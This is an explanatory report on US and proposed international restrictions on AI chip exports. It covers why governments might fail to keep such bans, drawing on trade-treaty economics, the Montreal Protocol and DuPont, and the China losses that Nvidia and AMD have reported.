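# Chip exporters' losses from AI trade restrictions and the pressure to relax them

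## What is sold, who sells it, and what a ban on trade with outsiders would cover

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors specialised for the large amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of these chips and the machines that make them, for national security reasons. The restrictions cost suppliers revenue, and suppliers have pressed governments to lift them. Several authors have proposed international AI agreements whose members would deny chips to any state that did not join. Such a ban might have to last for decades, and the governments enforcing it would be those whose companies most want to sell.

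### From design to finished accelerator

Nvidia, a US company, designs the large majority of the world's AI chips. AMD is its main American rival, and Broadcom helps large data-centre operators such as Google design their own chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). None of the three manufactures its AI chips. They send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. Nvidia's 2026 annual report lists two foundries, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea, but TSMC dominates the most advanced work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts TSMC's share of that work at around 90 percent. This draft treaty, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, also says that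 most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

A fast processor sits idle if data reach it slowly, so each accelerator carries stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make this memory. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron then assemble the units into complete systems, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes.

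Foundries and memory makers depend in turn on a few equipment companies. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. It also sells older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, mainly for less advanced chips. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan sell machines that lay thin films on the silicon and etch patterns into them.

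The table's 2025 market figures come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, except for TSMC's share of advanced processors, which is the MIRI estimate. The index is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000.

| Step | Main suppliers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | Largest firm 86% |
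| Advanced processor manufacture | TSMC, Samsung | TSMC about 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Index 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | About 90%, index 8,100 |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100%, index about 10,000 |

When a government blocks a sale of accelerators, the loss is shared by about a dozen companies along this chain, in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A ban on chipmaking machines hits the equipment firms directly and leaves the chip designers almost untouched. In both cases, a few large companies can each see what the policy costs them, while any gain in safety or security is spread thinly over everyone else. The companies therefore have a much stronger reason to lobby than anyone on the other side.

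Nvidia is also taking on more of the supply chain's risk. Uko (2026) reported in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* that the company had committed billions of dollars to reserve capacity through 2028 at nearly every stage, including packaging and testing. If a ban suddenly cut its sales, Nvidia would have to find other buyers for the output it had reserved.

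The same concentration makes a ban feasible. Scher and colleagues argue that such a narrow supply chain is fairly easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret, though they acknowledge that China already produces some notable AI chips. Concentration also affects how easily one member of a coalition can undercut the others by selling what they refuse to sell. No other company can fill an EUV order that ASML turns down, so that part of a ban depends on one company and, among governments, mainly on the Dutch. In memory chips, three firms under two governments could each fill orders the others declined.

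### Licences and the foreign direct product rule

An export licence is government permission to sell a controlled item to a given buyer or country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on licences for goods with both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes two lists that form the basis of the system. The Commerce Control List covers items by their technical characteristics. The Entity List names foreign companies and organisations whose activities US officials consider contrary to national security or foreign policy. Selling to them requires a licence even for some goods that could otherwise be exported without one.

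BIS reviews each licence application under a policy set by regulation. A presumption of approval or denial indicates the likely outcome but doesn't guarantee it. BIS clarified in October 2023 that it can still consider and approve individual applications under a presumption of denial. Sales can therefore resume one licence at a time, without a vote in Congress or a new regulation, and a company that wants a sale has to persuade only a small number of officials.

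A licence requirement that covered only exports from the United States would miss most AI chips, because Taiwan makes them. The foreign direct product rule can extend the requirement to chips made abroad. Suppose a Chinese company designs a chip and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan. Nothing in the deal passes through the United States, but the foundry uses American machines and software, so US law can treat the chip as the direct product of American technology. Where the rule applies, the foundry needs a US licence to deliver the chip, just as an exporter in California would.

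In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the foreign direct product rule to reach any firm that made chips for the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei with US technology or equipment. The October 2022 controls extended the rule to advanced computing. In December 2024 BIS extended it to chipmaking equipment and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which brought South Korean firms operating in China within reach. Countries whose policies aligned with Washington's received exemptions. The United States can impose part of the cost of its policy on other countries' companies without their governments' consent, though it also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on equipment. A coalition formed by treaty would presumably need its members' consent from the start.

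### The controls of 2022 and 2023

US officials sent notices to Nvidia and AMD limiting certain exports in late August 2022, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's client alert *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The general rule followed on 7 October and covered advanced chips, supercomputer components and chipmaking equipment bound for China and a few other countries. It restricted Nvidia's two leading accelerators, the A100 and H100. Nvidia then sold the A800 and H800 in China, with slower links between chips. The A800's links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, down from 600. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the test to use total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it processes, and performance density, which divides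 that figure by the chip's area. The A800 and H800 exceeded the new limits, and Nvidia announced the H20, L20 and L2. The H20 was an H100 with fewer processing cores but plenty of fast memory, which suited it more to running finished models than to training new ones. Each technical limit left room for a product just below it, and Nvidia kept selling accelerators in China for about three years despite controls meant to hold the country back.

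### Refusing chips to states outside an agreement

The closest treaty model is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out substances that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The present wording of *Article 4*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), required each party to ban imports of the first group of substances from non-parties from 1 January 1990, and exports to non-parties from 1 January 1993. Further paragraphs extend the bans to groups that the parties added later. An older wording applied the 1993 export ban only to parties operating under Article 5(1), the treaty's special terms for developing countries.

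Article 4 covers more than the chemicals themselves. Parties had to list products containing them and ban those imports as well, and to study whether they could restrict goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing any. They undertook to discourage exports of production technology to non-parties, and to give no new subsidies, credits, guarantees or insurance for such exports. Equipment for recycling the chemicals and technology for replacing them were exempt. Under paragraph 8, members may trade with a state that never joined if a meeting of the parties finds that it complies fully with the controls and has reported its data. The chemical producers had a commercial reason to accept these rules, since they could hope to sell substitutes.

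An AI agreement on this pattern would rely much more on export restrictions. Many countries could make CFCs, so barring their products from members' markets penalized them, but very few can make advanced accelerators. For most outsiders, losing access to chips would be the only sanction unless members also restricted AI services and the goods that embody them.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, against minimum safety standards. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to those countries. The proposal is modelled on the bodies that govern civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. Its "no undercut" policy, which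 keeps a buyer from shopping around until it finds a willing seller, comes from existing export control groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

The most interesting provision in Trager and colleagues' proposal is an optional one that would require a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Normally, punishing a state that breaks an agreement takes political will, and every member would rather leave the effort to someone else. With the restrictions already in domestic law, enforcement happens by default, and anyone who wants to stop it has to make the effort. Trager and colleagues concede that such an agreement would be harder to launch, and that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade that weakened or ended it. Another drawback may be that the provision does little to prevent a state from leaving its law untouched but issuing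 licences generously.

MIRI's draft is stricter, and it would make China a founding member, which matters for suppliers. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI capable enough to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Under Article VI, sales of AI chips among members would carry a presumption of approval. Sales of chipmaking machines among members would need the consensus of an executive council, at first just those two countries, because a state could otherwise join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. Sales of either product to non-members would face a presumption of denial. Scher and colleagues restrict machines more tightly because a factory stays useful for many years and a chip for only a few.

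The draft also covers ordinary advanced chips, defined as those made at 28 nanometres or finer. Members could sell these to outsiders only with the authorisation of the coalition's technical body. That would leave much less room to sell chips like the H800 and H20, but it would also bring many more products and suppliers under control. Outsiders could still use computing power in members' data centres over the internet, under monitoring, although Scher and colleagues say the coalition could ban this too if necessary. The precedents they cite for the sales ban are nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, CoCom (the Western system of export controls on the Communist bloc during the Cold War) and the recent US chip controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a lighter version, a "Secure Chips Agreement", in which parties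 would withhold large quantities of the most advanced chips from states that had not met international safeguards.

### Would members go on refusing?

All these schemes depend on governments continuing to refuse sales that their own companies want to make. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of ways to check compliance, lists shared export controls as an option but describes them as difficult to make robust against a member that later decides to break the agreement.

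Most of the evidence on this question comes from American controls on China, which is not representative of states that might decline a treaty. Because China is a strategic rival, US officials have a security reason to accept lost sales that they might not have with a friendly country that had reservations about inspections. China is also a very large market with its own chip industry and the means to retaliate, so the sums at stake and the pressure to relent are probably greater than they would be with most outsiders. China cannot end the controls by signing an agreement, whereas a non-member could usually get chips by joining the treaty. If China were inside the coalition, as MIRI's draft agreement proposes, the largest loss suppliers now complain of might disappear, but the draft's other provisions, such as limits on total chip production and a ban on research into better AI chips, would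 reduce their sales everywhere.

The United States has tried once to limit AI chip exports to most of the world. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 exempted 18 partner countries from licensing, capped the computing power that most others could buy, and kept a presumption of denial for China, Russia and North Korea. In May 2025, after a change of administration and amid protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed most of the rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

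## When a promise to refuse trade is believable

The United States gave up on enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule four months after issuing it. If members of a chip agreement warned that outsiders would get no chips, a state deciding whether to join would remember episodes like that. A threat is credible if whoever made it would still want to carry it out when the time comes. Before AI chips mattered, economists had worked out much of what makes a trade ban credible, mostly by studying pollution treaties.

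### Bans that pay the countries imposing them

Public goods such as an intact ozone layer benefit every country, whether or not it helped to pay for them. Each country does best by leaving the cost to others, which economists call free-riding, and there is no world government to make it contribute. In *Environment and Statecraft*, the economist Scott Barrett argues that a treaty therefore has to change incentives so that countries gain by cooperating, and that most treaties fail to do this.

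In *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (1997), Barrett found that a credible threat of trade sanctions may bring every country into an environmental treaty, provided the treaty also has a minimum participation clause, which keeps it from taking effect until enough countries have joined. If the threat works, members never have to block any trade.

The clause matters because a country's best choice depends on what the others do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, modelled this for a treaty whose members tax imports from outsiders. In a version with invented numbers, five identical countries consider joining, which costs each of them 3. An outsider loses 1 for every member that taxes it, and a member gains 0.5 for every outsider it taxes. A country that joins alone pays 3 and collects 2, so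 it stays out. If the other four have joined, staying out would cost it 4 and joining only 3, so it joins. The tipping point is two other members, when joining and staying out are equally good. Either everyone joins or no one does, and a clause that delays the treaty until membership has passed the tipping point removes the risk of joining too early.

Barrett and Dannenberg then tested the idea in a laboratory, where groups voted on whether to link trade to the public good. In some groups a single vote imposed the link on everyone, and in others the link needed a majority set by the tipping point. The single-vote groups tried linkage more often but coordinated less successfully, and the groups that needed a majority did better overall.

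A ban on chip exports is harder to sustain than a tax on imports, because members give up sales instead of collecting revenue. If each member in the example loses 0.5 per outsider instead of gaining it, no country will join until all four others have. Countries also differ greatly in how much they supply. A hundred members without Taiwan or the Netherlands could withhold very little, so a chip treaty's participation clause would work better if it counted suppliers rather than countries.

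Outsiders can also retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg criticise the economist William Nordhaus's proposal for a "climate club", which assumes that countries agree in advance not to retaliate against the club's tariffs. They argue that this promise is not credible, and that once retaliation is possible, linking trade to climate is more likely to leave every country better off staying out. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models an embargo among countries with different fuel needs and different exposure to environmental damage. Depending on how much the countries differ, the embargo can be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive.

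Carrying out a sanction usually hurts the country that does it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, explains how the Montreal Protocol avoided this. When some countries cut their production of CFCs, the business tends to move to countries that haven't, an effect called leakage. A ban on trade with non-members would prevent this, so members had a selfish reason to impose it, and according to Barrett the threat alone was enough. He contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which let parties suspend permit trading for a country that exceeded its emission limits. Shutting out a large buyer would lower the price of permits and hurt every seller, so the sellers might refuse to do it.

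Refusing chips to a large buyer looks more like the Kyoto case, because the coalition's own exporters bear the cost and its members regain no lost business. Something like leakage could appear if members also limited AI development at home. Their AI companies would then lose work to foreign rivals unless those rivals were short of chips, so they would have a commercial reason to want the ban kept. An agreement that restricted only exports would not give them that reason.

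Barrett also argues that severe punishments tend to be less credible. The more a state gains by staying out, the harsher the penalty must be to deter it, and the more the countries imposing it lose. Refusing to sell a state any advanced chips is about the most severe trade measure available. But *Sanctions*, a game-theory paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows that sanctions can extract concessions even if they harm both sides, and that the threat alone can be enough when it depends on what the target does next. A treaty that allowed chip sales to any state that joined would meet that condition, but the present US controls on China mostly don't.

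### Why a government may change its mind

A government can sincerely want a ban today and still prefer to drop it later. Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave this problem its standard form in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They call a policy consistent if it is the best choice in every period, given past events and given that later choices will be made the same way. Consistent policies often turn out badly because people act in advance on what they expect the government to do.

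One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose society would be best off with no houses there, but would want dams and levees to protect any houses that did get built. The government announces that it won't build any. People expect it to give in once the houses are standing, so they build, and the government then builds the dams and levees. A law against building houses on the plain would have produced a better result. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, it is efficient to let everyone copy it, but people would invent less if they expected the government to allow this.

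Members of a chip agreement would face a similar temptation. They want outsiders to believe the ban is permanent, because that belief leads states to join. But if a state stays out anyway, members gain from continuing the ban only if keeping chips from that state is in itself worth the lost sales. A state that foresees this has less reason to join. Exporters can foresee it too, and a company that expects a ban to end will want to keep its foreign customers and have a permitted product ready for them. Both make the ban easier to end.

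Kydland and Prescott stress that even a policymaker who takes the whole future into account goes wrong, because nothing makes later policymakers consider how their choices affect people's decisions today. Their remedy is to bind the government with rules. Trager and colleagues propose a rule of this kind, which would write trade restrictions into each member's own law. Case-by-case licensing leaves officials free to make the choice that looks best each time.

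The economist Mancur Olson explained why the pressure on those officials tends to come from one side. A member of a group will pay for a shared benefit alone only if its own share of the gain exceeds the whole cost. Suppose that lifting a ban would earn chip companies 25 and that a lobbying campaign costs 2. Any company expecting more than 8 percent of the gain will pay for the campaign alone, and Nvidia would expect far more than that. The public may gain 12 from the ban, but no citizen's share comes close to the cost of a campaign. Olson also noted that the member with the largest stake tends to pay most of the cost while the others benefit for free. If one company does most of the visible lobbying, the others may still want the ban lifted.

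### A test for one government

A simple inequality puts these pressures together. A government will keep denying chips to a given state while

D + P ≥ wV + T

D is the security value of denying the sales. P is the penalty to the government for breaking its word, including lost trust among allies and the trouble of changing a law. V is the profit exporters would make from selling, and w is the weight the government gives that profit. T is the revenue the government would collect by allowing the sales.

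The numbers in the table are invented. In the first row, D is 12 and P is 4. Exporters could sell chips worth 50 at a profit of 25, and the government values a unit of their profit half as much as a unit of its own revenue, so w is 0.5. The government then charges them 25 percent of sales, which they pay out of their profit.

| Case | D + P | wV | T | wV + T | Does denial hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
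| No charge on sales | 16 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 | Yes |
| 25 percent charge | 16 | 6.25 | 12.5 | 18.75 | No |
| 25 percent charge, domestic chips take half the market, D halves | 10 | 3.125 | 6.25 | 9.375 | Yes, narrowly |
| No charge, domestic chips take a tenth of the market, D halves | 10 | 11.25 | 0 | 11.25 | No |

The charge turns exporters' profit, which the government counts at half its value, into public revenue, which it counts in full. With these numbers, any charge above 14 percent would lead the government to break the ban. The temptation would be greater if exporters could pass the charge on to their customers, because their profit would stay at 25. A government that takes a share of licensed sales, as Washington has done with some chips for China, therefore gives itself a reason to license more sales. A treaty could reduce this danger by forbidding members to collect such charges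 on sales to outsiders.

Lobbying can end the ban even without a charge. In the first row, raising w from 0.5 to just above 0.64 would be enough. Exporters can also try to lower the government's estimate of D, for instance by arguing that the buyer will soon make its own chips. This may be easier, because D depends on judgements about future weapons and AI systems that no one can check, whereas a company's accounts give some idea of V.

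Import substitution, the replacement of imported chips with domestic ones, reduces the security value of denial on one side of the inequality and the sales exporters want on the other. P doesn't shrink with the market, so a ban can become easier to keep as the market it covers gets smaller. In the third row, this effect is just enough to make a ban hold again after the charge had caused it to fail.

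The order in which the two effects occur makes a large difference. The last row assumes that a small amount of domestic production removes much of the security value while leaving most of the sales in place. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) offer some theoretical support in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. They find that a dominant country's power over others rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply of an input. The difference between controlling 95 percent and 85 percent is large, because the extra 10 percent from other suppliers is a workable alternative for a medium-sized economy. They measure the ability to extract concessions rather than the security value of denying chips, but the two may fall together if a state sends its first domestic chips to its armed forces and leading laboratories. A ban would then be most fragile in the early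 years of substitution, when it has lost much of its purpose and exporters could still regain most of their old sales.

### Buyers who prepare in advance

Clayton and colleagues also show, in a model, that buyers act before any ban. A dominant country, which they call a hegemon, can threaten to cut off an input that others rely on. Foreign governments expect this, so they subsidise domestic alternatives and restrict use of the hegemon's product before it makes any demand. In the simplest version, which concerns payment systems and other financial services, every foreign country stops using the hegemon's services completely. All of them end up worse off than if there had been no coercion and no defence against it, because each ignores the harm its withdrawal does to the others.

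The hegemon can avoid this by accepting limits on its own power, for example through an international organisation. Other countries then have less reason to build alternatives, and the hegemon keeps more influence than it would without the limits.

A chip agreement's promise to supply has to be as believable as its threat to refuse. A state that expects members to invent new reasons for denying it chips will start its own chip industry whether it joins or not. Members would probably do better to deny chips only on grounds written into the treaty, and to make it hard for any member to add others. The MIRI draft limits the damage differently, by controlling chipmaking machines more tightly than chips, so a state preparing for a cut-off would find it harder to equip its own factories. That helps members keep their leverage, but it also gives outsiders more reason to think they need their own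 industry.

### When several governments must hold out together

EUV machines have a single source, so the test for one government's promise is mostly enough. For memory chips, South Korea and the United States would each have to believe that undercutting the other would lose it more later than it gained now.

Game theorists treat this as a game repeated every year. A member earns c in each year that everyone refuses to sell. If it undercuts the others, it earns d that year. The others then stop refusing too, and it earns p in every year after that. Its patience, δ, is the value it puts today on one unit due next year. Refusing forever is worth c/(1 − δ), while undercutting is worth d + δp/(1 − δ). Refusing is at least as good when

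δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p)

If d is 5, c is 3 and p is 1, the required patience is 2/4, or 0.5. The member has to value next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's.

Most governments would seem to pass that test easily, but the example's assumptions are lenient. If the forbidden market grew until the payoff from undercutting reached 9, the required patience would rise to 0.75. With the original payoffs, it would be about 0.71 if the other governments took two years to notice, which is possible when a government grants licences quietly. Patience also has to include the chance that the arrangement will still exist next year. A government that values next year at 90 percent of this one, but sees only an even chance that the coalition will last, has an effective patience of 0.45 and will undercut.

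Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) raises a deeper objection. Members are held together by the threat that one betrayal will end cooperation for good. But after a betrayal, they would all be better off refusing together again, earning 3 a year instead of 1, and nothing stops them from negotiating a return. A government that expects forgiveness has less to fear from undercutting. The usual result is that enough patience will sustain any cooperation, but Barrett shows that this breaks down with three or more players once they can renegotiate. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997), he found that full cooperation is possible only among a "small" number of countries, which can mean fewer than three or as many as two hundred, depending on the problem.

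The small number of governments that control the chip supply chain is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee cooperation. Barrett adds that cooperation is often hardest when there is most to gain from it, because deterring free-riders then takes the heaviest penalties. Even if AI is as dangerous as supporters of these agreements believe, that danger alone won't hold a coalition together.

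A powerful member might discipline the others. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, ask whether a hegemon should press foreign companies or their governments, and give the example of American efforts to keep ASML's machines out of China. Companies are often easier to push because each ignores how giving in affects the rest of its economy. But pressing the government lets the hegemon combine threats against several industries to change the behaviour of one over which it has little direct leverage. Either kind of pressure could keep a reluctant supplier in line, but no member can do the same to the hegemon.

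### What DuPont had to sell

The ozone treaty's trade ban had another advantage, because the largest CFC producer, DuPont, came to want the controls. The American chemical company made more than half of the CFCs produced in the United States in the mid-1970s. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) provides much of the evidence for the view that DuPont simply saw a profit in selling the replacements, though the paper's own account is more complicated.

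DuPont at first fought regulation of CFCs. In the 1970s it warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Consumer pressure and an American ban on most aerosol uses then left the industry with too much capacity, and CFC prices, after inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont had found possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but they were too toxic or too expensive, and no customer would pay more for a substitute while CFCs were still on sale. It stopped funding the research in the early 1980s.

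British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In 1986 DuPont concluded from its own modelling that CFC production shouldn't grow, and that September it announced support for international limits. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, its managers understood that the new chemicals would sell for five to ten times the price of the old ones, with higher margins and fewer competitors. Customers would accept the higher price because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. Only government action could create such a market. DuPont also wanted to avoid stricter American rules that would not have applied to its European rivals, and it preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years to the ten that US regulators were considering.

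Other accounts of the industry support the commercial explanation. Rabe (2026) describes chemical companies as deeply divided over the treaty, and says those already patenting the next generation of chemicals saw an advantage in its trade restrictions and subsidies. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* adds that DuPont's executives realised that limits on supply would raise the price of CFCs, so the company could profit from them while it introduced their replacements.

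*Du Pont*, a Greenpeace case study, accuses DuPont of denial and then delay. In June 1975 the company advertised that it would stop producing CFCs if reputable evidence showed harm. The following month, a trade magazine quoted its chairman calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale". The Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation, records that in January 1990 DuPont said ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". Maxwell and Briscoe report that by 1991 its executives were urging the government to move faster.

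These accounts are consistent if DuPont supported controls only as fast as its substitutes could become available. Its officials said science drove the decision, and the evidence did become much stronger in 1987 and 1988. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that science, political pressure and profit were all necessary. The profits were less certain than the company had hoped. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning instead of buying a new chemical, Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs, and some of the substitutes soon faced restrictions too.

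Chipmakers have much less to gain than DuPont did. CFCs were barely profitable by the time DuPont changed sides, whereas AI accelerators are Nvidia's most valuable product. The ozone treaty also phased out CFCs everywhere, so customers had to buy substitutes, which the CFC producers were best placed to sell. Outsiders who are refused chips will still want them, and their own domestic manufacturers are best placed to supply them, so a ban may create a market for companies such as Huawei.

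Chipmakers could replace some of the lost sales. They could sell weaker chips, but Nvidia's H20 shows how these undermine a ban as well as why companies like them. Renting out computing power is more promising. If outsiders could use data centres inside the coalition, as the MIRI draft allows under monitoring, Nvidia could sell chips to the operators and lose fewer sales. However, a US rule of November 2026 already targets remote access, so suppliers can't count on that market staying open. An agreement might also require chips with built-in ways of checking how they are used, which would make older models obsolete and favour whichever company had the new design ready. ASML and the other equipment makers have no obvious substitute, since members are unlikely to want outsiders to have any machine that makes advanced chips.

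The MIRI draft also limits total production, which could help suppliers in a way that an export ban cannot, because scarcity might raise prices enough to make up for some of the lost volume, as DuPont expected with CFCs. The size of the gain would depend on demand for the remaining chips from companies in member countries, and governments might tax it away, as Congress did with CFCs.

Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for companies within an industry that would gain from regulation, and building coalitions of "the green and the greedy". A chip ban would likely benefit mostly the chipmakers' customers. AI developers and data-centre operators in the coalition countries would face less competition for scarce accelerators without foreign buyers. They are few and large, so by Olson's reasoning they could organise as easily as the chipmakers. But they also depend on the chipmakers for supply,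 so they may be reluctant to campaign openly against them.

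## What Nvidia and AMD report losing in China

In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier. Only $2.4 billion of this, roughly 2 percent, came from accelerators sold to China under US licences. Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive, gave that figure on 17 November and said the shipments had stopped, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Her predecessor, Jensen Huang, had put the Chinese market at $50 billion a year. People quote both kinds of figure as the cost of export controls, although the first is revenue from actual sales and the second is an estimate of market size.

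The word "loss" has four meanings in these discussions. A write-down is an accounting charge for stock or commitments that have lost value. Unshipped orders are sales that a company had lined up but couldn't complete. A falling share of revenue means that China brings in less relative to the company's other markets. An estimate of lost potential sales covers sales that nobody ever ordered. Auditors check write-downs and revenue once a year. Nobody outside the company checks the other figures, and US securities law gives forecasts some protection from lawsuits if they come with suitable warnings.

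### Write-downs

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its 2026 annual report, describes how such charges arise. The company orders components well ahead, sometimes by more than a year, and can't cancel some of the orders. If demand then collapses, it must write down its inventory to what it can still sell for, and record the cost of components it has promised to buy but no longer needs. Across all its products, Nvidia set aside $2.3 billion for inventory and $3.0 billion for purchase commitments that quarter, and the H20 accounted for most of the combined total. The H20 charge alone reduced Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by about ten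 percentage points.

A write-down measures cost, so it leaves out the profit the company hoped to make. Suppose a chip costs $40 to make and would have sold for $100. If the company can't find a buyer, it records a charge of $40, and the lost $60 of profit appears nowhere in its accounts.

Write-downs can also turn out too large. Nvidia first warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion, then reused some of the materials. By August 2025 it had sold about $650 million of H20s outside China, which let it release $180 million of the amount it had set aside (Nvidia, 2025). When written-down stock sells, the company has little cost left to record against the sale, so part of the earlier loss becomes profit in a later quarter.

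AMD took a smaller charge on its MI308, which was also a weakened accelerator made for China. In April 2025 it warned investors of charges of up to about $800 million, and it recorded roughly that amount in the second quarter. Each company's charge came to a little over 3 percent of its previous year's revenue. AMD recovered more of its money. In the last quarter of 2025 it sold about $390 million of MI308s to China and released about $360 million of what it had set aside.

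These charges were large partly because both companies had designed chips for China to fit just under the earlier limits, and those chips had few other buyers. If a coalition refused to sell standard accelerators to countries outside it, its suppliers could sell the same chips elsewhere, and a long notice period would let them cut their orders before the restrictions began. The Montreal Protocol gave that kind of notice, with more than two years between its signing and the first import bans.

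A sudden ban would be more dangerous for Nvidia now than in 2025 because the company has committed to buying much more. Nvidia reported that its supply and capacity commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's automated summary of the company's filing, gives a figure of $390 billion for October. If a ban left just over 1 percent of those commitments without a use, the charge would match the one for the H20.

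After the H20 charge, which followed a US decision, Nvidia's next China charge was a $0.4 billion write-off on the H200 in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year. Nvidia already held US licences for the H200 but said the Chinese government had restricted the sales. Estimates of the cost of US export controls should therefore exclude this write-off, or at least count it separately.

### Orders that never shipped

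Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to 27 April 2025, before the licence requirement stopped sales. It reported that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the next, a total of about $10.5 billion in less than four months. AMD expected the same requirement to reduce its 2025 revenue by about $1.5 billion, including $700 million in the second quarter.

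These are the best estimates of forgone revenue that either company has published, because they cover a short period and a product customers were already buying. They may still be too high. After two rounds of controls, Chinese buyers had good reason to order early in case of a third, so some of the orders may have been for chips they would otherwise have bought later.

Nvidia's sales after Washington relented give a better idea of how far to trust such figures. In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held that August, Kress said that some Chinese customers had received licences in the previous few weeks but that Nvidia hadn't shipped anything under them. Fortune (2025) reported the company's estimate that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if "geopolitical" issues were settled. It sold about $50 million that quarter. According to VectorShift, a software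 company that publishes summaries of earnings calls, the large orders never came, and Nvidia blamed geopolitics and an increasingly competitive Chinese market. By the end of the fiscal year, H20 sales under the licences had reached about $60 million, at most 3 percent of Nvidia's estimate for that one quarter.

When a company estimates how much a ban is costing it, it assumes customers would buy if the ban ended. In August 2025 that assumption was wrong, and Nvidia's estimate was at least thirty times too high.

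Nvidia has also underestimated its sales to China. In August 2026 it forecast revenue of $108 billion for the next quarter, assuming no revenue from selling data centre computing products to China. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there, which accounts for less than a third of the $7.8 billion by which it beat the middle of its forecast. Leaving China out is a cautious way to plan, because investors prefer an unexpected sale to a missing one, so the assumption of zero shouldn't be read as a prediction that Nvidia would sell nothing there.

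Blackwood (2026) reported in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the current quarter, on the same assumption. This time Nvidia has also stopped shipping, although Kress didn't explain why or say whether the halt would last. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the whole of the previous quarter were smaller than the forecast's margin of error, which is 3 percent either way, or $3.9 billion. The forecast also covers an extra week, worth about $9 billion at the forecast rate, which would obscure the effect of losing China in a comparison of the two quarters.

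### China's share of Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia's annual reports cover a longer period. Its fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2022 is the last one that ended before the controls began. The table has two sets of columns because Nvidia changed how it assigns sales to places. Until late 2025 it assigned most sales to the place where it billed the customer. It now uses the location of the customer's headquarters, and it recalculated fiscal 2024 and 2025 on that basis in *Segment Information*, a note in its 2026 annual report. The figures for China include Hong Kong.

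| Fiscal year | Total revenue | China, by billing location | Share | China, by headquarters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $26.9bn | $7.1bn | 26.4% | – | – |
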